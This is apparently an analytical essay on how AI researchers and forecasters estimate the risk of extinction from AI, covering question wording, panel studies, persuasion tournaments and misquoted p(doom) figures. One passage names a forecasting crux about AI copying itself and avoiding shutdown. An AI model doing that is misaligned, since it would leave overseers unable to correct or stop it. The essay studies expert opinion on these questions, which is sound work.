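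The two questions mean different things, so this difference is not a framing effect. AI systems could fail to do what their makers intended even if researchers had done plenty of safety work, for example because a company in a hurry ignored it. Disasters caused by too little safety research are therefore roughly a subset of disasters caused by AI systems that don't do what people intended, and the specialists' median estimate for the subset was lower. They passed a consistency test that the two groups in the AI Impacts survey failed, although the specialists had the advantage of seeing both questions. A few specialists may still have given the subset the higher estimate, which the medians would not show. The specialists' estimates also can't be compared directly with the 5% and 10% from AI Impacts, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without anyone going extinct.

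### All tasks and all occupations

Question wording has had a far greater effect on AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will surpass people. AI Impacts asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, will be feasible. It asks others about full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the researchers predicted it would come more than half a century later.

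| Round | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In his blog post on the 2023 results, *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect AI to become better than people at everything and then go largely unused for generations. Slow adoption should not explain their answers, even though hospitals and courts might keep employing people long after machines could replace them, because respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Both questions also exclude jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

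Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or an economic collapse might give a later date for full automation. Also, before respondents reach the question about full automation, they forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything.

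Answers of "never" may also widen the gap. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded them as 100 million years and included them in the average. If a fifth of respondents say that machines will never be able to do every occupation, the other four-fifths must reach an average probability of 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%, which could delay the group's date by decades. If more people say "never" about occupations than about tasks, part of the gap comes from including those answers in the average.

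Forecasts also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. Half the people forecasting HLMI received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years until each. The others received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and supplied the probability of HLMI within each. In 2023, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the second group's took 34 years.

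This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats both times, so the shift is still evidence of a change. But the survey gives two dates for when AI researchers expect machines to do all human work, 2042 and 2098, and no good reason to prefer either.

### Percentages and odds

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk have not shown such a gap, but a test on the public produced a far larger one. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the test in connection with a forecasting tournament on existential risks. When it asked college graduates for the existential risk from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million,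 which is 750,000 times lower.

The institute changed the answer format and the example probabilities together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Either could have had a large effect. People answering in percentages tend to use whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1%, while people answering "1 in X" can make the risk ten times smaller by typing another zero. Someone who has just read the lightning example may decide that extinction is much less likely and pick a number to match. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need four groups: percentages with and without the lightning example, and odds with and without it.

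Nobody appears to have run the test on AI experts. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might influence their respondents, although technical training and knowledge of AI could protect them. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that, as far as she knew, the effect had been observed only once.

Grace doubts that researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny fraction of a percent. Someone whose true estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no obvious reason to answer 5%. It would be even stranger if people who answered 10% or 50% meant minuscule risks. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for something much smaller, but this hardly affects the results. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less. If all of them had meant one in a billion, the mean would have been at most a quarter of a percentage point lower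 and the median wouldn't have changed.

This is a good reply to the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and write it down badly, but a weaker one to the possibility that they have no number in mind until somebody asks. Zaller and Feldman argue that survey respondents build their answers from whatever thoughts are at hand, and a blank box followed by a percentage sign brings different thoughts to mind than a list of freak accidents. If they are right, both answers would be sincere, and neither would be a misreporting of the other.

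Grace's most persuasive argument addresses this possibility too. If a few examples of rare events could permanently cut people's estimates by a factor of a million, those who think about AI risk most should have come across such examples and ended up with very low estimates. Yet researchers who have thought about the subject a lot report similar or somewhat higher risks than those who haven't. One weakness of this argument is that people who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it. Even so, a hidden effect anywhere near that large seems unlikely among experts. An effect of a factor of two or five is more plausible, and a factor of five would move the median from 5% to 1%.

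It is also unclear which of the public's answers is better. An estimate of 1 in 15 million implies near-certainty that AI won't destroy humanity, which few people who have never studied AI could justify, but they probably couldn't justify an estimate of 5% either.

Other formats have produced very high answers, though from unusual groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general AI Impacts question for people attending a talk on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and their mean was about 50%. The question offered ranges to choose from instead of an empty box, and it added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". If audience members took this to mean that nobody tries to stop the danger, their estimates are more comparable to Paul Christiano's 50% for a world without any policy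 effort than to his 22% for takeover in the world he expects. People who attend such a talk are also likely to be more worried than the average AI researcher, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey, so the comparison can't show how much the format contributed.

### Open and closed questions

All the questions discussed so far mentioned extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at University College London instead used an open question in their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys can cite this as a sign that researchers worry about extinction only when asked about it.

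The two results are compatible, because researchers can assign extinction a given probability and still name a different worry when an open question asks for their main concern. Suppose 100 researchers all put the probability of extinction at 10%, but 97 of them are more troubled by deepfakes, surveillance or unemployment, which are already happening or seem close. The median estimate would be 10%, and 3% would name existential risk as their main concern.

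AI Impacts found a similar ranking when it gave researchers a list of scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each one deserved. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. If each researcher had been allowed only one choice, AI with the wrong goals could easily have received just a few percent. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and that their data don't show which reason respondents had in mind.

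The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is small, but it shows directly that people can worry about both an AI catastrophe and nearer-term harms. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use of AI and another 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. These two groups make up 66% of participants, so at least 6% must also have been among the 40% who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Participants who chose malicious use may also have been worried about extinction, because that category included the development of biological weapons.

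Asking experts whether they agree with a statement can also make the same opinion look different. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, described by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might give either answer, depending on what she thinks "plausibly" means, so the result doesn't show that most of these researchers reject the danger.

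The University College London survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, points out that only 4% of the people invited replied, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and that the team excluded about a fifth of completed responses. But a bias in who replied would have to be enormous to turn a leading concern into one that 3% of respondents mention. The finding is good evidence that extinction is rarely the first thing AI researchers think of, but very weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

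### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of specific risks and doubted that most respondents were doing it.

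Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that there should be at least one survey to find out, without excluding work on everything else. This defends asking about extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how AI Impacts asks. In a later FAQ, she added that the survey invitation describes the topic as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk, and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

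Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, has to answer 10%, although her overall estimate of disaster from HLMI is 2%. A headline that left out the assumption would exaggerate her estimate by a factor of five. The three extinction questions do not assume HLMI, yet their means were higher, at 14.4% to 19.4% compared with 9%, so the assumption does not explain why those answers were higher.

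A broader complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that asking for the probability of human extinction implies that the possibility deserves an estimate, and some people may feel that answering 0% would be rude or careless. AI Impacts can't measure this effect by comparing versions of its question, because all of them mention extinction. The 3% figure from University College London doesn't measure it either, because that survey asked about concern. A fairer test would be to include extinction in a long list of possible outcomes, some of them absurd, and check whether researchers gave the absurd ones 5% too.

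The extinction questions cover a broader outcome than the headlines suggest. AI Impacts combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and never asks about extinction alone, so no version of the question supports the claim that "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction." Grace lists the combined wording among the survey's real limitations. She notes that some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. For example, a researcher who thinks people will survive but lose all influence over their future can answer 10% while seeing a 1% chance that everyone dies.

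Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, objecting that it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. If this vagueness were inflating the estimates, a question that named a mechanism should have received lower ones. But the loss-of-control version, which names a broad mechanism, received the highest mean of the three in 2023. A stricter test would ask researchers to write out, step by step, how AI could kill everyone and then give a probability. Some might fail to find a convincing route and lower their estimates, as van Erven would presumably expect. But a detailed story can also make an event seem more likely than it is, so higher estimates after the exercise wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

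## Asking the same people again

Each AI Impacts survey uses a new set of respondents, so differences between surveys could come from changes of mind or from changes in who replied. A panel study can separate the two because it follows the same people over time.

Panels also have weaknesses. People drop out between rounds, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Respondents who remember their first answers may repeat them to seem consistent. The first survey may also prompt some respondents to read about AI risk, so that they no longer resemble the colleagues they are supposed to represent.

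What happens between rounds also matters. Some researchers wait a few years before asking again, which tests whether estimates are stable. Others have participants spend weeks arguing with people who disagree, to see whether they keep their estimates afterward.

### The 2016 respondents three years later

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Only 84 replied, and 49 gave forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that the team could match to their earlier ones. The year by which these 49 people, as a group, gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 one.

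Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers, whose date was 2060. Calculated the same way, the date for everyone in the 2016 survey was 2058. So the field looked steady even though the panel's date moved by 14 years. But the panel had only 49 people and the shift was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

As in the AI Impacts surveys, the panel's answers depended on whether people supplied years or probabilities. Everyone got the same format both times.

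| What people supplied | People | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 (in 2063) | 40 (in 2059) |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

People who gave years moved their 50% date slightly earlier. Those who gave probabilities cut their estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years by more than half, even though that period now ended three years later. The panel's later date seems to come mostly from this second group. Some individual answers were very unstable. Among the 27 people who gave years, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI fell from over 11,000 years to about 625, so at least one person must have cut an answer by more than 10,000 years.

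The panel and the new sample also differed on smaller milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel. The new sample's forecasts were earlier than those from 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones. The panel showed no such shift, and members who gave years tended to move their forecasts later. The 2019 question asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public, not just when it would be feasible. This change might explain the panel's later dates, but the new sample answered the same question and still gave earlier ones. Some of the field's growing confidence in fast progress may therefore have come from new people joining it rather than from people changing their minds.

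Zhang and colleagues repeated the question that asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and 68 people answered it in both 2016 and 2019. The published result for this panel is a score that combines all five probabilities, counting "extremely good" as 2, "more or less neutral" as 0 and "extremely bad" as −2. The mean score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019.

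Individual members' scores probably changed, even though the group's mean barely did. The change in the mean score has a standard error of 0.092. With 68 people, this implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.092 × √68, or about 0.76. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the panel moved up or down by more than three-quarters of a point, which is most of the distance between "on balance good" and "more or less neutral".

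The standard errors also give a rough test-retest correlation. The standard error of the 2016 mean was 0.086, so if the scores were about as spread out in 2019 as in 2016:

correlation ≈ 1 − 0.092² / (2 × 0.086²) ≈ 0.43

People's positions in 2016 therefore only modestly predicted their positions in 2019. Heise's method needs three rounds, so it can't be used here to separate noise from real change. Still, the pattern looks like the hypothetical case in which researchers swap positions while their average stays the same.

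A person's score can also stay the same while her estimate of extinction risk changes. If she takes ten percentage points from "more or less neutral" and gives five to each extreme, her probability of an "extremely bad" outcome could double from 5% to 10% without changing her score. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2% among all 373 people who answered the question in 2019, most of them new respondents, and 5% again in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

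### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the Institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time.

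The Institute wanted to reward accuracy, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. For long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other forecasters' answers and earn more the closer they get. This rewards people for understanding each other's opinions, not for being right about extinction. The Institute also gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants had a reason to persuade as well as to listen.

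In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and about six times for catastrophe.

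*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments.

Those findings concern the gap between two groups, and views within each group could still have changed. In a separate survey of the participants, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38%. The difference is only 0.155 percentage points, but it makes the estimate about two-fifths lower. It may be due more to who answered the survey than to anyone changing their mind.

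The tournament may also have been a weak test of how readily forecasters change their minds, because the arguments for AI risk may have been poorly made or read by few people. Participants had dozens of questions to deal with, on topics from asteroids to engineered viruses, and one later wrote that discussion in his team tailed off. Critics doubted that the experts included enough people who could make a strong case for AI risk.

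By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on one question. Superforecasters thought an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts said 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

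The two groups were equally accurate, which gives outsiders no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate and doesn't show that either estimate is right. The groups often agreed about the next few years while disagreeing about the rest of the century, and their accuracy on questions where they agreed can't show which group understands the long run better.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

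In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and one main question. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

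The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Each caller had to summarise the other's position and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

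The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a functioning economy.

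| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most participants changed their estimates. Six of the concerned group lowered theirs and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Because the sceptics moved in both directions, their median rose slightly while their mean fell. The small change in their median obscures the fact that at least nine of the eleven revised their estimates.

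Arguments from the other side explain little of this movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another participant cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and one gave no explanation.

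The sixth person had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the project's definition, and may have been just as worried as before. A panelist's p(doom) can fall when they have only changed their mind about which bad outcome to expect.

Selection could also have caused some of the convergence. People chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if they haven't changed their minds, because their first answers were extreme partly by chance. The sceptics had all put extinction below 1% in 2022, but one of them began the 2023 project at 3%. Chance is only one possible reason for that difference, since the new question also covered lasting collapse, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out since the tournament.

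### Why so little changed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. They asked participants to list the best arguments for each position, and the lists mostly matched. Both sides mentioned, for example, that killing everyone would be hard and that AI was improving quickly. The team took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

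A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the other side left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and that some of them were unlikely. This matters because the sceptics relied on the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A long chain of uncertain steps leads to a low estimate of extinction risk if survival is treated as the default, and a high one if disaster is. The sceptics could therefore repeat many of their opponents' points without recognising that those points treated disaster as the default.

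Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement was about the next few years. They and the participants came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each side, by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

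The rules of probability partly explain why no crux did better. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe, if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe, if no crux)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if not, she will lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current estimate (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%). Someone with a very low estimate can't coherently think a large increase is likely. If she starts at 0.1%, for example, she can't think she has more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because her estimate today would then already have to be above 0.1%.

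The two sides were much closer on some long-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics expected this to happen around 2450, and the concerned group expected it around 2045.

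A large part of the disagreement was about timing, but timing and the possibility that a few people might survive in remote places don't explain all of it. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, against 32% for the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues found two starting points underlying these differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fate of other animals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Neither assumption is really about AI, so two months of discussing AI would not necessarily change either one.

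### Panels that ask about smaller disasters

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one 2026 wave, panellists updated their AI timelines. These are not estimates of extinction risk, and the AI Impacts surveys show that the two can change independently.

The next report on risk was the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June of that year. It covered the risk of AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, rather than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

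Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe of the same size, which is surprising after four years of rapid progress. But the two groups had different members. Roughly two-fifths of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they were probably more worried than most AI experts. The 2026 report compares scenarios and types of forecaster, not the same person's answers at different times, so it can't show whether anyone's view of catastrophe has been stable. Later waves could if they repeat the question.

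In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, a repeated survey designed to bring a group closer to agreement (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Experts rated 24 risks and explained their ratings, then saw other people's anonymous answers and could change their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if AI developers and governments carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%. These results can't be compared with a 3% or 25% chance of extinction, because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005.

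The headline results are averages across the panel, so they don't show how far any individual expert moved between rounds. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, which should let other researchers work this out. An expert who changed her answer might have realised she had misread a definition, learned something from a colleague's explanation, or just felt uncomfortable being far from everyone else. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous people, but experts can still see what the majority thinks.

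### Settled judgement or resistance to evidence

Participants may have barely changed their views in two months of argument because they had already thought the question through, not because they were stubborn. People should change their views only if they learn something, and many participants had heard the main arguments before. A superforecaster who had spent four months on the tournament in 2022 may have had little left to learn from another round in 2023.

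Measuring changes in percentage points can also make sceptics look more stubborn than they are. Suppose both sides hear an argument that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Someone who starts at 25% should rise to 40%, while someone at 0.1% should rise only to 0.2%. The gap between them grows by almost 15 points even though they responded equally to the argument. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median odds rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the sceptics moved nearly as much as the concerned group, though neither moved far.

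Each side gave the other's opinion little weight, which is harder to explain. Even a sceptic who finds every argument unconvincing has learned that 11 informed people put the risk around 25%. If she gave their view just 5% of the weight in an ordinary average, her estimate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.3%. The sceptics' median rose only to 0.12%, which implies a weight of less than 0.1%. Averaging the odds geometrically, a common alternative that gives small probabilities more influence, implies a weight of about 3%. The same calculation gives about 5% for the concerned group, even if their whole shift was due to the sceptics, which they mostly said it wasn't.

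There are reasonable excuses for this. The sceptics already knew from the tournament that many experts were more worried than they were, so they may have adjusted for this before the project began. They may also have been reporting independent impressions, in which case they were right to ignore other people's conclusions. But if these were all-things-considered views, each side was giving almost no weight to the other's judgment. That is hard to defend now that the tournament's superforecasters and experts have proved about equally accurate on short-term questions.

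One reader of the Institute's summary wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade sceptics who are intelligent and have a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. His argument is fair, but it assumes that people who are good at forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead can also recognise a good argument about the next 80 years, which nobody has shown. The sceptics also face few consequences if they are wrong, since a forecast about 2100 is unlikely to embarrass anyone who makes it today.

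Social pressure may keep both groups from changing their estimates. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people trust their peers to notice important evidence, though people may also just prefer to agree with their friends. Either way, if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its old estimate long after the evidence has changed.

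The different starting points explain the results better than either settled judgement or stubbornness alone. People who disagree about whether the world usually changes slowly can hear the same arguments, respond sensibly, and stay far apart. The Institute can check whether they do respond sensibly, because the participants wrote down in advance how much various events by 2030 would change their estimates. If a sceptic said she would move from 1% to over 3% after a finding that AI had copied itself and avoided shutdown, and she stays at 1% when that happens, she can't blame a lack of new evidence. The same goes for a concerned participant who said she would lower her estimate if there was no such finding by 2030, and then doesn't.

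## What individuals have said over the years

Some famous researchers and executives have given estimates of AI extinction risk under their own names for years, so readers can trace how each person's stated position has changed. These people also often explain what changed their minds. Surveys and panels rarely name their participants, so readers can't follow one respondent's answers over time, and survey forms seldom let respondents explain a change of view.

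These records are also much messier than survey data. Each interviewer asks a slightly different question, and most readers see only the number in the headline.

### How to compare two statements

The first step is to collect first-hand statements, meaning ones the person wrote or that exist in a recording or transcript, and to date them by when the person made them. Lists of estimates don't always give that date. One public table of p(doom) figures gives May 2025 for an estimate of 5 to 50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Legg gave those numbers in 2011, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The table therefore makes an estimate from 11 years before ChatGPT's release look like one made after it.

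The next step is to code each statement for its outcome, time span, condition and type of view. For Legg, the outcome was human extinction, the time span was within about a year of human-level AI, and the condition was that somebody builds such AI. The type of view is less clear, but he probably wasn't relying on other people's estimates, because he said he didn't think anybody had a good one.

In 2023 an interviewer gave his own p(doom) as somewhere between 10% and 90%, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, said he would probably give that range too. Lists now show 10% to 90% as Leike's estimate, which is fair, but he might have chosen a narrower range if the interviewer hadn't given his own first.

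Two statements prove that someone changed their mind only if the person could not consistently have believed both at once. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2050 and, a year later, a 15% chance of extinction ever. She may not have changed her mind, because the second question covers more time. If she says 15% by 2050 and later says 10% ever, she must have changed her mind, because the chance of extinction ever can't be lower than the chance of extinction by 2050.

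Most differences between two statements by the same person fall into four categories. The person may have responded to new evidence, answered a different question, or given a different type of view, such as an all-things-considered estimate instead of an independent impression. Otherwise, the change is unexplained. Unexplained changes include the day-to-day noise that Paul Christiano described in his own estimates, and real changes of belief whose reasons the speaker kept private. A speaker's stated reason for a change is decent evidence but not proof, since people don't always know why they changed their minds.

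### How lists mislead

Three copies of PauseAI's undated *List of p(doom) values* describe Hinton's estimate differently. An older PauseAI copy gives it as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI goes unregulated. Another PauseAI copy gives it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, with no condition. The third copy notes that he recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. A reader who sees only one copy can't know that the question has changed, and the third copy puts a figure for good outcomes next to a figure for doom as if one had replaced the other.

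Online tables have listed Yoshua Bengio's estimate as both 50% and 20%. In 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophe at around 20%, based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. Whoever entered 50% may have mistaken that input for his final estimate. The Astral Codex Ten list of March 2023 gave Scott Aaronson's estimate as 2%, and a table updated in October 2026 gives it as 5 to 50%. He may have changed his mind a lot or used a different definition of doom, and the figures alone don't show which.

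Lists can also mislead while quoting someone accurately. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hinton's independent impression, a risk above 50%, but omits the 10 to 20% he gave moments later. Someone who reads only that quote will think he expects disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026, gives only the 10 to 20%, and from that figure alone a reader will think he expects humanity to survive.

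If Anyone Builds It objects to single p(doom) figures, arguing that they hide what the speaker assumes about society's response. Two people might both say 80%, one because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe and the other because he thinks people could prevent it but won't. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, says that his 60% chance of avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". If governments ruled out a pause tomorrow, his p(doom) should rise sharply even though he had learned nothing new about the technology.

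### Geoffrey Hinton

Before 2023, Hinton said little in public about AI causing human extinction. That spring he told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", and in May he left Google to speak freely about the risks. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had suddenly switched his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Large language models had turned out far more capable than he expected, and copies of a digital network can share what they learn almost instantly, which brains can't do.

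Hinton's belief really did change. He announced the change himself, gave reasons, and left a job he had held for a decade. Nobody can measure how large the change was, because he had published no earlier probability. It seems to have been mostly about timing. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is 50 years off can already believe it will be dangerous when it comes, and feel no need to say so.

Later in 2023 Hinton put the chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity at about 10%. In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked whether anything had changed since that estimate. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. Sajid Javid, the programme's guest editor, remarked that the estimate was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything." Newspapers reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years.

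The reports exaggerated the change in Hinton's estimate. He had already given METR the same 10 to 20% six months earlier, and he accepted the idea of a rise only after somebody suggested it. His 2023 estimate was also for a different outcome, a 10% chance of catastrophe rather than extinction. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The bottom of his new range is therefore consistent with his 2023 estimate, but the top isn't. At most, he became a little more worried between 2023 and mid-2024, for reasons he didn't give.

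Hinton's figures of 10 to 20% and above 50% represent different types of view, as he explained when he gave both. People still misread them. In January 2026, for example, a newsletter writer described them as a fall from 50% to 15% and inferred that Hinton thought the field was responding to his warnings.

Because Hinton gives so much weight to other people's opinions, his public range is a poor gauge of his own. Suppose he averages his own 50% with a typical outside estimate of 5% and gets 15%. His own estimate then has a weight of only about 22%:

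0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%

If a new model frightened him into raising his own estimate to 70%, the average would be about 19%, and he could still say "10 to 20%" in every interview. His independent impression would be far more informative, but he usually doesn't share it.

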